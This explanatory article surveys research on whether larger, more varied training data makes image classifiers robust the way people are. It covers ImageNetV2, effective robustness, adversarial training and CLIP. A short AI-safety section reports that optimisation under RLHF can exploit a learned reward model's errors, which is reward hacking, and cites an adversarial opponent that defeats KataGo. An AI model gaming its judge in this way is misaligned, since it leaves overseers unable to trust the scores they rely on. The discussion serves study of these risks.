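# Whether larger and more diverse training data yields human-like robustness

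## What is being asked, and the two kinds of robustness

An image classifier is a program that takes the pixel values of a picture and returns a label, such as "dog" or "chair". Nearly all modern classifiers are neural networks, which engineers train on labelled pictures by adjusting millions of internal numbers until the network's labels mostly match the ones people supplied. A classifier is robust to the degree that it keeps its accuracy when pictures change in ways that should not affect the label. Robustness is usually judged against human performance because people handle such changes easily. Someone who knows what a dog looks like can recognise one in fog, in a cartoon or in a bad photocopy, but classifiers with excellent scores on ordinary photographs have often failed to do so.

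One proposed way to make models more robust is to train them on more data from more varied sources. Whether this works depends a good deal on which changes the models should be robust to and on what counts as human-like.

### One dog, four pictures

Suppose a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a dog. An artist makes a pencil sketch of the same dog. A programmer blurs the photograph with a standard filter. An attacker changes the photograph's pixel values by amounts too small for anyone to notice, using a search program to find changes that make this classifier label the image "frog".

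For a classifier trained on photographs, the sketch is a *natural distribution shift*. A distribution here is the pool that pictures come from and how often each kind appears, and a shift is a difference between the training pool and the test pool. The shift is natural when it arises from how people make or collect images, such as a new photographer, a new country, an odd viewpoint or another style. The blurred photograph is a *synthetic distortion*, made by a fixed computation that doesn't depend on the model being tested. The attacker's picture is a *worst-case input*, also called an *adversarial example*, found by searching within stated limits for a picture on which the model fails.

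*Measuring Robustness to Natural Distribution Shifts in Image Classification* (Taori, Dave and colleagues, 2020) draws the lines differently. It calls a shift natural if all its images are unmodified and synthetic if someone modified images to test robustness, so blur and adversarial examples both count as synthetic. That category is too broad for a question about training data, because a blur filter stays the same from one model to the next, whereas an attacker runs a new search against each model.

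Much of the evidence comes from two collections of pictures, ImageNet and the much smaller CIFAR-10. Russakovsky, Deng and colleagues (2014), in *ImageNet Large Scale Visual Recognition Challenge*, report that ImageNet held 14,197,122 labelled images by August 2014, sorted under 21,841 concepts. The yearly contest built on it used 1,000 of those categories, with photographs from Flickr and other search engines and labels checked by paid crowd workers. "Trained on ImageNet" usually means trained on the contest's 2012 training set of about 1.28 million pictures. Krizhevsky, in *The CIFAR-10 dataset*, lists 60,000 colour pictures in ten classes, 50,000 of them for training. Each picture is 32 pixels by 32, with a red, a green and a blue value per pixel, or 3,072 numbers in all. This is small enough for experiments that would need far too much computation on ImageNet.

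### Average error and worst-case error

Write *p* for the distribution of ordinary pictures and *L*(θ, *x*, *y*) for the loss, a number that grows as a model with internal settings θ does worse on picture *x* with true label *y*. Ordinary training tries to make the average loss small:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\,[\,L(\theta,x,y)\,]$$

Robustness to a distribution shift is the same kind of average, taken over *q* instead of *p*, where *q* is the distribution of sketches or of blurred photographs, for example. Anyone with a fair sample from *q* can estimate it.

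Worst-case robustness puts a maximum inside the average. In the formulation of Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, the adversary gets to alter each picture before the model receives it:

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim p}\Big[\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty\le\varepsilon} L(\theta,x+\delta,y)\Big]$$

Here δ is the alteration and ε is the *perturbation budget*, the largest alteration the test allows. Measuring the size of δ requires a norm. *It Is All About Data* (Xiong, Tegegn and colleagues, 2023) defines the ℓ∞ norm as the largest change to any single value. A budget of 8/255 lets every colour value move by up to 8 steps on the usual scale of 0 to 255, all at once. The ℓ2 norm is the straight-line distance between two pictures, treated as points in a space with one axis per value. Both norms are stand-ins for "too small to matter to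 a person", and Mądry and colleagues call better notions of perceptual similarity an important direction for research.

Ford, Gilmer and colleagues (2019), in *Adversarial Examples Are a Natural Consequence of Test Error in Noise*, define both kinds of robustness in terms of the error set *E*, the set of all pictures that the classifier gets wrong. Robustness to a corruption is the probability that a random picture from the corrupted distribution *q* falls outside *E*. Adversarial robustness is the probability that a random ordinary picture lies more than ε away from the nearest point of *E*. The first depends on how much space the errors take up and the second on how close the nearest error is, so a classifier can do very well on one and very badly on the other.

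Suppose each test picture has 1,000 permitted variants and a classifier fails on exactly one of them. Its accuracy is 99.9% if the variants are chosen at random and zero if an adversary chooses them. Real pictures have far more variants. If each of the 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 picture can only go up or down by ε, there are 2^3072 variants, or about 10^925. A classifier that is right on 99.9% of them is wrong on about 10^922. Even a failure rate of one in a trillion, too low for random testing to detect, leaves about 10^913 failures for a search to find.

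The count proves only that this could happen. Ford and colleagues explain why one should expect it, starting with a linear classifier, whose error set is everything on the far side of a flat boundary. Add random noise with standard deviation σ to each value of a picture, and suppose the classifier errs on a fraction μ of the noisy copies. The nearest error then lies at ℓ2 distance

$$d=-\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(\mu)$$

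where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. The number of values *n* does not appear in this formula. It does appear in the distance to a typical noisy copy, which is σ√*n*. For CIFAR-10 with σ = 0.1 and a 1% error rate, the typical noisy copy is 5.54 away and the nearest error is 0.23 away, over twenty times closer. Random noise spreads its effort over 3,072 directions, of which only one matters, and an adversary spends everything on that one.

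Neural networks are not linear, but the ones Ford and colleagues measured approximately followed the formula. For one ImageNet photograph of a panda, random noise of typical size 31.4 made the network answer "miniature poodle" 0.1% of the time. A directed search found a change of size 0.189 that caused the same mistake.

The formula also shows that even a large drop in the average error rate moves the nearest error only modestly farther away. For that distance to grow from 0.23 to 0.5, a bit more than double, the error rate in the same noise has to fall from 1 in 100 to about 3 in 10 million.

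Gilmer, Metz and colleagues (2018), in *The Relationship Between High-Dimensional Geometry and Adversarial Examples*, found the same pattern when they trained a network to tell apart points on two concentric spheres in 500 dimensions, a toy problem whose right answer they knew exactly. After training on 50 million points, the network made no mistakes on 20 million random test points, but a search found mistakes at an average distance of 0.18 from typical points on the inner sphere. By comparison, the closest two of 10,000 random points on that sphere were 1.25 apart. The researchers also proved that any model that misclassifies a small fixed fraction of the inner sphere must have errors near most points on that sphere, at an average distance that shrinks like 1/√*n* as the number of dimensions, *n*, grows.

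More data could still help there, though. A simpler network whose form suited the problem reached a perfect solution with the same 50 million points. With only 1 million, it again passed the 20 million random tests but had errors that a search could find.

Later work makes the geometric argument more precise but changes it little. *How adversarial attacks can disrupt seemingly stable accurate classifiers* (2023) presents a model in which, as the dimension grows, almost every point has a perturbation that causes an error, while random perturbations, even much larger ones, almost never do. *The Role of Input Dimensionality in the Emergence and Targeted Control* (2026) summarises the general result that if the data distribution is "concentrated", meaning that most of it lies near any region of non-negligible size, then most correctly classified inputs are close to an error. It is much less clear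 whether photographs are concentrated in this sense. Xiong and colleagues reviewed 77 papers on data and adversarial robustness and complain that most of the formal derivations assume simple synthetic distributions that real datasets do not resemble.

### Training against the worst case

If ordinary training minimises the average, the obvious response is to minimise the other expression instead. This is *adversarial training*, and Mądry and colleagues gave it its standard form. For each training picture, the procedure first attacks the current model. It computes the gradient of the loss, which indicates how to change each pixel value to make the loss rise, takes a small step that way, pulls the result back inside the budget if it has strayed out, and repeats:

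$$x^{t+1}=\Pi_{\varepsilon}\big(x^{t}+\alpha\,\mathrm{sgn}\,\nabla_x L(\theta,x^{t},y)\big)$$

(α is the step size and Π is the pulling back.) Then it updates the model on the altered picture with the original, correct label. The attack has to start over after each update because the alteration that was worst for the old model may be harmless to the new one.

The usual score for such a model is *robust accuracy*, the share of test pictures it still gets right after the strongest attack tried within the budget. Mądry and colleagues reached 46% on CIFAR-10 against their strongest attack. Gilmer and colleagues note that finding the nearest error is NP-hard in general, so an attack may miss errors within the budget, and a better attack can only lower the score.

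### What "human-like" could mean

In the weakest sense, a model has human-like robustness if it gets as many pictures right as people do in a given set of sketches or blurred photographs. In a stricter sense, it must also make the same mistakes. A person and a model that each get 90 out of 100 pictures right may miss the same ten or a completely different ten, so researchers use a measure called error consistency to calculate how far the overlap in errors exceeds chance.

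In the second sense, which worst-case tests aim to measure, a model is robust if no change that leaves people's judgement intact alters its answer. Such a model can still fail, but only where people would also waver. People misread pictures too, and they might have adversarial examples that nobody has found, since it is hard to search a brain for them. High robust accuracy is at best partial evidence of this kind of robustness, because an ℓ∞ budget covers one family of harmless changes and leaves out others, such as rotations and stickers.

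A model can match people's score on blurred photographs, miss quite different ones, and still fall to an alteration that nobody can see.

### Three positions

The optimistic view is that larger and more varied training sets are closing the gap between human and machine robustness. Geirhos, Narayanappa and colleagues (2021), in *Partial success in closing the gap between human and machine vision*, tested people and models on the same distorted images and reported that the best models now match or exceed people's accuracy on most of their tests. The biggest effect they found came from larger training sets. They express "cautious optimism" and state that their subject is non-adversarial robustness. Taori and colleagues are less optimistic. They measured effective robustness, which is accuracy on a shifted test beyond what accuracy on the original test predicts. More diverse training data was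 the only intervention that improved it on several natural shifts, but the improvement came nowhere near closing the gap, and some models trained on 100 times the usual data showed no gain.

Sceptics reply that large models have already seen the test conditions in training. Mayilvahanan, Zimmermann and colleagues (2024), in *In Search of Forgotten Domain Generalization*, studied CLIP, a method for learning from web images paired with their captions, and concluded that web-scale training "merely creates the illusion" of generalising to new domains. They attribute this to domain contamination, meaning that the training set still contains many other sketches and paintings even after every copy of a test image is removed. Li, Klein and colleagues (2025), in *LAION-C*, raise the same objection about blur and noise, which are common in web images. But when they built distortions that are rare even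 on the web, the best models matched or beat the best human observers, so familiarity with the test conditions cannot fully explain the models' robustness.

A third camp holds that worst-case robustness needs something other than more ordinary images. Mądry and colleagues argue that it needs a different training objective and larger networks. Schmidt, Santurkar and colleagues (2018), in *Adversarially Robust Generalization Requires More Data*, attribute the difficulty to sample complexity, the number of examples needed to reach a given error. They prove that even in a simple model of the data, robust learning can need far more examples than ordinary learning, whatever the algorithm.

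The optimists and the sceptics are arguing over the same test scores. The third camp is concerned with a different kind of robustness, so its view is compatible with either of the others unless improving one kind also improves the other. The evidence on whether it does is mixed. Ford and colleagues found that adversarial training on CIFAR-10 also improved accuracy in random noise, and they regard vulnerability to adversarial changes and vulnerability to noise as one phenomenon. Geirhos and colleagues found that stronger adversarial training on ImageNet left models more vulnerable to random degradations. Taori and colleagues found that robustness to synthetic changes, including adversarial ones, was at best a weak predictor of robustness to natural shifts. The link between adversarial robustness and robustness to Gaussian noise looks real, but it would be rash to assume that it extends much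 further.

### Why the distinction matters in AI safety

Many plans for training advanced AI systems use one learned model to judge another. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, for example, a reward model trained on people's ratings scores the main system's outputs, and training pushes the main system towards whatever scores well. *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* (2023), an essay from the research nonprofit FAR.AI, argues that exploiting the judge's mistakes then becomes part of the training objective. The "adversary" may be nothing more than gradient descent. A judge that is right about 99.9% of ordinary outputs therefore offers little protection, because the optimisation moves the outputs towards the other 0.1%. The essay rates this risk as high when a system trains against a learned reward and lower when it imitates demonstrations. It also doesn't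 expect general competence to fix the problem. In its main example, researchers trained an opponent that won 97% of its games against KataGo, a superhuman Go program, using less than 14% of the computing power that went into KataGo. The essay gives subjective odds of 20% that adversarial robustness is solved before AI transforms society and 35% that it is never solved, where "solved" means only that nobody can practically exploit such systems to cause a catastrophe.

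## ImageNet classifiers on newly collected test photographs

The mildest natural shift is a new set of photographs collected by the same procedure as the old one. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues built such a set for *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019) because researchers had tuned their models against the same ImageNet test pictures for almost a decade, and that tuning might have raised the published accuracies a lot.

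### Building ImageNetV2

The team collected new photographs from Flickr, using the original search procedure and roughly the same upload years. Crowd workers saw grids of 48 pictures for a category and picked out those that belonged to it. At least ten workers judged each picture, and the share who picked it is its *selection frequency*. The grids also contained pictures from the original test set, so the team could estimate selection frequencies for those too. They then sampled ten new pictures per category to match the selection frequencies of the original pictures. The resulting dataset, ImageNetV2, has 10,000 photographs.

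Every model did worse on it, by roughly 11 to 14 percentage points. The best one fell from 82.9% to 72.2%, and AlexNet, a much older network, from 56.5% to 44.0%. Bad luck can't explain this, since the sampling error with 10,000 pictures is about one point either way. Tuning to the old pictures doesn't explain it well either. If newer models owed their scores to tuning, their progress should have shrunk on the new pictures, and it grew slightly instead. The scores lie close to a straight line:

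$$\text{acc}_{\text{new}} = 1.11\cdot\text{acc}_{\text{orig}} - 20.2\%$$

Recht and colleagues concede that tuning might have caused an equal drop in every model's accuracy, which this test would miss. They favour the explanation that small differences in how people selected the new photographs made them slightly harder. They sampled two more test sets from the same candidates, favouring pictures with a higher selection frequency, the share of workers who picked them. Accuracy was 3.2 points below the original on the set with an average selection frequency of 0.85, and 2.1 points above it on the set with an average of 0.93. Selection frequency can't fully explain the drop, though, because models lost about 12 points on ImageNetV2 even though its average was 0.73 and the original's was 0.71.

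### Five people take the same test

Photographs that are harder for models are not necessarily harder for people. *Evaluating Machine Accuracy on ImageNet* (Shankar, Roelofs and colleagues, 2020) compared models with five human labellers, all of them co-authors of the paper. ImageNet is hard for people to label because its categories include 118 kinds of dog. The five practised on other photographs from the original test set and wrote a guide to the categories. Each then labelled 2,000 shuffled photographs, half from the original test set and half from the new one, which took a median of 36 hours.

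The scoring accepted any valid label, because a photograph filed under "desk" may also show a screen and a mug. These are the percentages correct:

| | ImageNet | ImageNetV2 |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-50, a standard network | 84.2 | 75.7 |
| AdvProp, trained partly on adversarial examples | 93.6 | 88.3 |
| FixRes, trained on a billion Instagram images | 95.5 | 89.6 |
| Person A | 91.9 | 91.1 |
| Person B | 94.7 | 93.9 |
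| Person C | 96.2 | 96.7 |
| Person D | 95.7 | 94.8 |
| Person E | 97.3 | 96.5 |

All five people stayed within a point of their original score, while the models in the study lost 5 to 8 points. Under the usual scoring the models lost 11 to 14 points, so ambiguous labels probably account for part of that drop. The rest looks like a real difference between people and models, and a billion extra training images did not remove it. Person A, for example, scored lower than AdvProp and FixRes on the old photographs but higher than both on the new ones.

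The experiment tested only five people, all unusually well trained for the task. Labellers A, B and C had also reviewed labels for the same pictures more than six months earlier, but D and E had never seen them and their accuracy held up just as well. With 1,000 pictures per test set, each score is uncertain by a percentage point or two, so the experiment shows that any drop in human accuracy is small but doesn't rule one out.

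People and models also failed on different pictures. All five people misclassified the same ten pictures, nine of dogs and one of a monkey. All 72 models misclassified the same 27 pictures, 19 of which belonged to object categories such as "cup" and "nail". On object categories in ImageNetV2, Person C scored 99.8% and FixRes 89.1%.

### Effective robustness

If accuracy on new photographs mostly follows accuracy on old ones, a high score on ImageNetV2 may reflect high accuracy on ImageNet rather than robustness. To separate the two, Taori and colleagues tested 204 ImageNet models under 213 conditions. By their count, 78 were standard models, 86 had an intervention meant to make them robust, and 30 were trained on far more data. (These counts add up to 194, not 204.) The interventions included adversarial training, training on distorted or altered images, and changes to the network's architecture.

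Their main natural tests were these:

- ImageNetV2.
- ObjectNet, which shows objects in a variety of scenes.
- Still frames from two video collections, ImageNet-Vid-Robust and YTBB-Robust.
- The same two collections under a stricter rule, by which a model must be right on a frame and on up to 20 similar frames around it.
- ImageNet-A, a set of photographs that a ResNet-50 had misclassified.

Their formula for the effective robustness of a model *f* is

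$$\rho(f)=\text{acc}_2(f)-\beta(\text{acc}_1(f))$$

where acc₁ is accuracy on the original test set, acc₂ is accuracy on the shifted one, and β gives the shifted accuracy that one would expect from a standard model with that original accuracy.

To find β, they take only the standard models and convert each accuracy *a* to its logit, ln(*a*/(1 − *a*)). They fit a straight line that predicts the shifted logit from the original one, then convert the prediction back to a percentage. This keeps every prediction between 0% and 100%, whereas the raw ImageNetV2 line above predicts an impossible accuracy of −9% for a model that scores 10% on ImageNet. Logits also give more weight to gains near the top. Going from 90% to 95%, which halves the errors, is a bigger step in logits than going from 50% to 60%.

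Suppose models that score 75% on ImageNet usually score 63% on ImageNetV2, which is about what the raw line predicts. A model that scores 75% on ImageNet and 69% on ImageNetV2 then has an effective robustness of 69 − 63 = 6 percentage points. For a model that scores 85% on ImageNet, the line predicts about 74% on ImageNetV2. If it scores only 69%, its effective robustness is about −5 points.

A method can raise ρ by lowering a model's ordinary accuracy, so Taori and colleagues also report *relative robustness*, τ, the change in accuracy on the shifted test set from adding the method to an otherwise identical model. A useful method has positive ρ and positive τ. Both measures apply to one particular pair of test sets, and ρ can change with the choice of reference set. *Do Generalisation Results Generalise?* (2025) makes a similar correction for language models, removing the effect of performance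 on familiar data before comparing results on several shifted test sets.

### More of the same data

In the experiment most relevant to the training-data question, Taori and colleagues trained ResNet-50 networks on random fractions of the ImageNet training set, from 1/2 down to 1/32. Larger fractions gave higher accuracy on both ImageNet and ImageNetV2, but the models stayed on the existing line relating the two accuracies, so effective robustness (ρ) did not improve. Cutting the number of categories from 1,000 to 500, 250 or 125 had no effect on ρ either.

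Miller, Taori and colleagues (2021), in *Accuracy on the Line*, found the same thing in a much larger study of more than 3,000 models. They trained models on random subsets of CIFAR-10, ranging from 1% to 80% of the data, and tested them on CIFAR-10.2, a newly collected counterpart. One line fitted the results with an R² of 0.99, where 1 would mean every model sits exactly on the line. The pattern held for four other shifts, including artificial fog and satellite photographs from later years. Changing the network's size or training time also moved models along the line, and even old methods such as nearest neighbours, which copies the label of the most similar training picture, fell on it.

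More of the same data does help, but only as much as the resulting gain in ordinary accuracy predicts, which is little. On the ImageNetV2 line, raising ImageNet accuracy from 75% to 85% narrows the gap between the two tests from about 12 points to about 11. However, all of these experiments used subsets of existing training sets, and Taori and colleagues say extra data might start to raise ρ only when accuracy on the original test is close to its ceiling.

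Miller and colleagues offer a simple model of why the line appears. Take two classes of points in *d* dimensions, centred on μ and −μ, with random noise of size σ in every direction. A linear classifier that looks along direction θ has accuracy Φ(θ·μ / σ‖θ‖), where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Now let the shift move the centre to *a*μ + *b*Δ, where Δ is a random direction, and change the noise to *c*σ. Substituting gives

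$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_2)=\frac{a}{c}\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{acc}_1)+\frac{b}{c\sigma}\cdot\frac{\theta\cdot\Delta}{\|\theta\|}$$

The term in acc₁ gives a straight line with the same slope for every classifier. (Φ⁻¹ stretches percentages much as the logit does.) The remaining term depends on how closely θ lines up with Δ. In high dimensions two unrelated directions are almost perpendicular, so this term shrinks like 1/√*d* and every classifier falls near the line.

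More data from the original source can improve θ, which raises acc₁, but it carries no information about Δ. Data from other sources might, and a classifier trained on it could then score above the line. An adversary who chooses Δ after seeing θ can make the last term large and negative, and the line is then useless for prediction. The model is far too simple to describe photographs, but it explains why the source of extra data could matter more than the amount.

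### Data from elsewhere

In the testbed of Taori and colleagues, ρ did not rise consistently with the amount of extra training data. On ImageNetV2, a ResNet-152 trained on 11,000 ImageNet categories had a ρ of 2.1 points, the highest among models at least as accurate as a ResNet-50. Several networks trained on a billion Instagram images reached about 1.5. NoisyStudent, which used a Google collection of 300 million images, reached 1.1, so its accuracy dropped by 7.5 points instead of the expected 8.6. The 6 points in the worked example is nearly three times the highest of these values.

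A ResNet-101 trained on the same Google collection scored −0.23. Five BiT-M networks, trained on the full ImageNet collection with all its categories, also fell below the line, at −0.3 to −1.4. So some models trained on similar data showed gains, while others showed none. These networks also differ in architecture and training method, and the testbed results don't show which difference was responsible.

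Gains were much larger on ImageNet-R, a set of paintings, sculptures and other renditions, where models trained on extra data had a ρ of up to 29.1 points. Taori and colleagues warn that the Instagram training images may include many such renditions. If so, part of the gain comes from familiarity with the test style.

Miller and colleagues studied fine-tuning, in which a model trained on one dataset continues training on another. ImageNet networks fine-tuned on CIFAR-10 or satellite photographs gained accuracy but stayed on the usual line, while those fine-tuned on pictures from wildlife cameras followed a different one. The researchers guess that ImageNet's variety of viewpoints helped with cameras in new positions but did little for satellites, which always point straight down. When ImageNet networks classified CIFAR-10 pictures without fine-tuning, their accuracies on the old and new test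 sets were closer together. CLIP models used this way were slightly above the usual CIFAR-10 line.

### Whether synthetic tests predict natural robustness

New photographs are expensive to collect and check, so a computer-generated test that predicted natural robustness would be very useful. Taori and colleagues calculated each model's effective robustness on synthetic and natural tests, then correlated the two, excluding the standard models. A correlation of 1 would mean perfect prediction, and 0 would mean none.

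| Natural test | Average over distortions | Average over adversarial attacks |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNetV2 | 0.25 | −0.04 |
| ObjectNet | 0.06 | −0.19 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, single frames | 0.60 | 0.30 |
| YTBB-Robust, single frames | 0.50 | 0.35 |
| ImageNet-Vid-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.65 | 0.84 |
| YTBB-Robust, worst nearby frame | 0.52 | 0.70 |
| ImageNet-A | 0.02 | −0.12 |

Performance under the attacks is a good predictor for only one kind of test, which scores a model on its worst frame among many near-identical ones. This correlation is not very surprising, because the test is itself a small worst-case search. Even on such a test, ImageNet-Vid-Robust, adversarial training brought little benefit. Adversarially trained models had an average effective robustness (ρ) of 6.7 points, but the ResNet-50 versions had an average relative robustness (τ) of −8.5. An ordinary ResNet-50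 did better on the worst frames because it was more accurate to begin with.

Renditions are an exception. On ImageNet-R, one adversarially trained network had a ρ of 22.7 points and a τ of 5.7, so the method helped by both measures. No such gain appears on ImageNetV2, and when Recht and colleagues tested an adversarially trained model on their new CIFAR-10 pictures, it lay almost exactly on the line.

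### When the line bends, scatters or reverses

Effective robustness makes sense only if β describes standard models well. β fits almost perfectly on ImageNetV2, but on ImageNet-A Taori and colleagues had to fit two separate lines, one for models less accurate than the ResNet-50 used to choose its pictures and one for more accurate models. The less accurate models score close to chance. Above the ResNet-50's accuracy, each extra point on ImageNet brings at least 8 points on ImageNet-A.

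Miller and colleagues found a worse failure in Camelyon17, a tumour-detection dataset of tissue images whose test images come from a new hospital. Models with 95% accuracy on images from familiar hospitals scored anywhere from about 50%, which is guessing, to 95% on those from the new one, a range that no single baseline can summarise.

The trend was also weak for CIFAR-10 pictures with Gaussian noise (R² = 0.44). This may be because the noise breaks the simple model's assumption that the shift scales the data's random variation equally in all directions. Real photographs vary much more in some directions than in others, and adding noise that is equal in all directions changes that pattern. When the researchers added noise with the same pattern of variation as CIFAR-10, R² rose to 0.93.

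The correlation can even become negative, so that models with better scores on familiar data do worse on shifted data. Sanyal, Hu and colleagues (2024) show in *Accuracy on the wrong line* that this can happen when noisy training data is combined with nuisance features, which are inputs irrelevant to the right answer. Shortcuts that work only in the training data can have the same effect, because models use them in place of the features that matter.

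*DeconDTN-Toolkit* (2026) examines data pooled from several sources, where the mix of labels within each source changes after training. It reports that accuracy on the worst-served group in familiar data did not reliably predict the same score after the change, whereas the size of the change did. This finding is based on five training runs and concerns worst-group accuracy, so it has little bearing on the ImageNetV2 result, but it suggests caution about applying the line to other measures and other kinds of data.

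*Agreement-on-the-Line* (2022) compares how often pairs of models give the same answer on familiar inputs and on shifted ones. It links a linear trend in that agreement to a linear trend in accuracy, which offers a way to check for the accuracy trend without labels for the shifted data.

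## CLIP and the effect of a more varied training set

In the ImageNetV2 comparison, models trained on a billion images scored only a point or two above the line that ordinary ImageNet models follow. OpenAI's CLIP (Contrastive Language-Image Pre-training) models scored far above it. They were trained on 400 million web images, each paired with its accompanying text. *Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision* (Radford, Kim and colleagues, 2021) reports that they were "much more robust" than ImageNet models of equal accuracy. But CLIP's training set was about 300 times the size of ImageNet's, more varied, and captioned, so the result alone doesn't show which of these differences mattered.

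### How CLIP learns and classifies

CLIP has two neural networks. An image encoder turns a picture into a list of numbers, and a text encoder turns a caption into a list of the same length. Crabbé, Rodríguez and colleagues (2023), in *Interpreting CLIP*, set out the training objective. Take a batch of *B* image-caption pairs, and let *s*ᵢⱼ be the cosine similarity of image *i* and caption *j*, which is 1 when the two lists point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Half of the loss is

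$$-\sum_{j=1}^{B}\log\frac{\exp(s_{jj}/\tau)}{\sum_{i=1}^{B}\exp(s_{ij}/\tau)}$$

The fraction is the probability that the model assigns to the right image for caption *j*, out of all the images in the batch. The model also learns τ, a scaling number. If the right image has a similarity of 0.3 to the caption, the three other images have 0.1 each, and τ is 0.1, the fraction is about 0.71. The other half of the loss uses the probability of the right caption for each image. Training is called "contrastive" because it raises the similarity of matching pairs and lowers it for the rest, and it doesn't require anyone to sort the images into categories first.

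To classify a picture, the user writes one caption per category, such as "a photo of a dog", and the model picks the caption most similar to the picture. ImageNet has 1,000 categories, so it needs 1,000 captions. Researchers call this *zero-shot* classification because the model wasn't trained on labelled examples from the task, although it may have seen pictures of dogs in its training data.

### Accuracy on the shifted test sets

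Crabbé and colleagues tested CLIP models and ImageNet models on ImageNet and on five shifted test sets: ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ObjectNet, ImageNet-A and ImageNet-Sketch, which consists of black-and-white sketches. These are some of their results, in percent. (ViT stands for vision transformer, a type of network, and ViT-L is larger than ViT-B.)

| Model | ImageNet | Average of the five shifted sets |
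|---|---|---|
| ViT-B/32, trained on ImageNet labels | 75 | 35 |
| ViT-B/32, OpenAI's CLIP | 63 | 50 |
| ViT-L/14, OpenAI's CLIP | 75 | 72 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP trained on LAION-2B | 74 | 66 |
| ViT-L/14, CLIP trained on DataComp | 79 | 76 |

The first and third rows have equal ImageNet accuracy, but CLIP scores more than twice as high on the shifted sets. The line that Crabbé and colleagues fitted to ImageNet models predicts 34% on the shifted sets for a model that scores 75% on ImageNet, so the larger OpenAI model has an effective robustness of about 38 points. That model is also a bigger network, but size can't account for the result, because the ViT-B/32 version of CLIP scores 12 points lower than its counterpart on ImageNet and 15 points higher on the shifted sets.

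CLIP's advantage varies widely across the five sets. *Data Determines Distributional Robustness in Contrastive Language Image Pre-training (CLIP)* (Fang, Ilharco and colleagues, 2022) reports that most ImageNet models lose about 12 points on ImageNetV2, while OpenAI's CLIP models lose about 6. If those losses apply to the two models with 75% accuracy on ImageNet, accuracy on the other four sets must average about 28% for the ImageNet model and 73% for CLIP. So most of the gain comes from sketches, artworks, odd viewpoints and ImageNet-A. On ImageNetV2, the mildest shift, CLIP loses about half as much as most ImageNet models, but the five people who took that test lost at most one point.

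The size of the gain also depends on using ImageNet as the starting point. Crabbé and colleagues cite Shi and colleagues (2023), who used a set of Flickr photographs as the reference instead and found no model, including CLIP, significantly more robust than the others. A model trained on ImageNet performs best on ImageNet, so its accuracy can drop further on other data, whereas CLIP was never fitted to ImageNet in particular. The gap between 35% and 72% is still real, but "robust" here means robust to a shift away from ImageNet.

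OpenAI never released CLIP's training data, but LAION-2B and DataComp are public. The model trained on DataComp scores 4 points higher than OpenAI's on both measures, and both models have an effective robustness of about 38 points. These scores date from 2023 or earlier, so they are not a ranking of current encoders.

### Five possible causes

Fang and colleagues tested five explanations for CLIP's robustness: the size of the training set, the choice of images, the use of language in training, the use of language at test time, and the contrastive loss. (The CLIP paper had already ruled out the network's architecture and size.)

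They dismissed dataset size mostly because of the earlier experiments with random fractions of a dataset, which stopped well short of 400 million images. Scores from Crabbé and colleagues allow a rough check at larger scale, because LAION-400M and LAION-2B come from the same kind of web crawl and differ about fivefold in size. For the three networks trained on both, the larger set adds only 1 to 2 points of effective robustness.

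The accuracies behind that check are rounded to whole percentages, so even this small gain is uncertain.

**Language in training.** To isolate the effect of captions, Fang and colleagues needed one set of images with both captions and labels. ImageNet's published files have no captions, but many of its photographs came from Flickr, where the original text was still available. The team used the web addresses in the full ImageNet collection to identify the Flickr pictures that were in the 2012 contest's training set, and removed offensive text. This left 463,622 images with their titles, descriptions and tags, which they named ImageNet-Captions. The text includes the category name for 94% of the images.

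They trained one ResNet-50 on these images as a CLIP model, using the captions, and others as ordinary classifiers, using the labels. If captions made models robust, the CLIP model should beat a classifier of equal ImageNet accuracy on the shifted sets. The scores in percent were:

| Training data | ImageNet | V2 | R | Sketch | ObjectNet | A |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All images, with captions | 31.5 | 24.0 | 10.9 | 2.7 | 9.1 | 3.0 |
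| 30% of images, with labels | 29.3 | 23.1 | 10.8 | 3.6 | 6.0 | 2.5 |
| 40% of images, with labels | 33.8 | 27.6 | 13.0 | 4.7 | 7.9 | 2.8 |
| All images, with labels | 48.7 | 40.0 | 21.6 | 10.8 | 15.8 | 3.8 |

The caption-trained model's ImageNet accuracy falls between those of the models in the second and third rows, so those two are the fair comparisons. It does a little better than both on ObjectNet, a little worse than both on sketches, and about the same elsewhere. These differences don't resemble the advantage of OpenAI's models. Captions were also a much less efficient way to learn ImageNet's categories, since training with labels on 40% of the images gave higher ImageNet accuracy than training with captions on all of them.

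Half a million captions may be too few to train a text encoder well, so Fang and colleagues repeated the experiment with a new image encoder and the text encoder that OpenAI had trained on all 400 million captions. ImageNet accuracy rose to 35.6%, or 38.3% when they kept the text encoder fixed, but effective robustness did not improve.

The second control keeps the images varied but removes most of the language. It uses YFCC-15M, a collection of 14.8 million Flickr images with English titles or descriptions. CLIP models trained on this collection show effective robustness. Fang and colleagues first trained a network on the images alone with SimCLR, which teaches a network to recognise two altered copies of the same picture as a pair. Then they searched the captions for the names of ImageNet categories. If an image's text named exactly one category, they gave the image that label, and they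 discarded the rest. They used the 1,694,125 labelled images, which they call YFCC-Classification, to turn the network into an ordinary classifier.

This classifier scored 35.7% on ImageNet and averaged 18.8% on the shifted sets. A CLIP model trained on the full captions scored 37.9% and 19.9%, so the two were about equally robust. An ImageNet-Captions model trained on labels scored higher on ImageNet, at 41.2%, but averaged only 17% on ImageNetV2, ImageNet-R, ImageNet-Sketch and ObjectNet, and less if ImageNet-A is included.

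To test the effect of language at test time, the team ran over a hundred variations on the captions that CLIP uses to classify images. They tried up to 80 templates per category, no template, random words around the category name, and different synonyms. The wording changed accuracy a lot, but any gain in effective robustness came only from lowering accuracy, and mixing in random guesses had the same effect. To test the contrastive loss, they evaluated networks trained on ImageNet images with several contrastive methods and found little or no effective robustness. MAE, a non-contrastive method, did somewhat better, for reasons they could not explain, but stayed far below CLIP.

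Fang and colleagues conclude that the more diverse training distribution is the main cause. Their experiments show that the choice of images matters and that captions of this kind add little, but they are weaker evidence that diversity is the reason, because none of them varied diversity while holding everything else fixed. Both control datasets even come from the same website, though people chose the pictures differently. ImageNet's builders searched by category, while YFCC contains whatever users uploaded with English text.

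### Mixing sources

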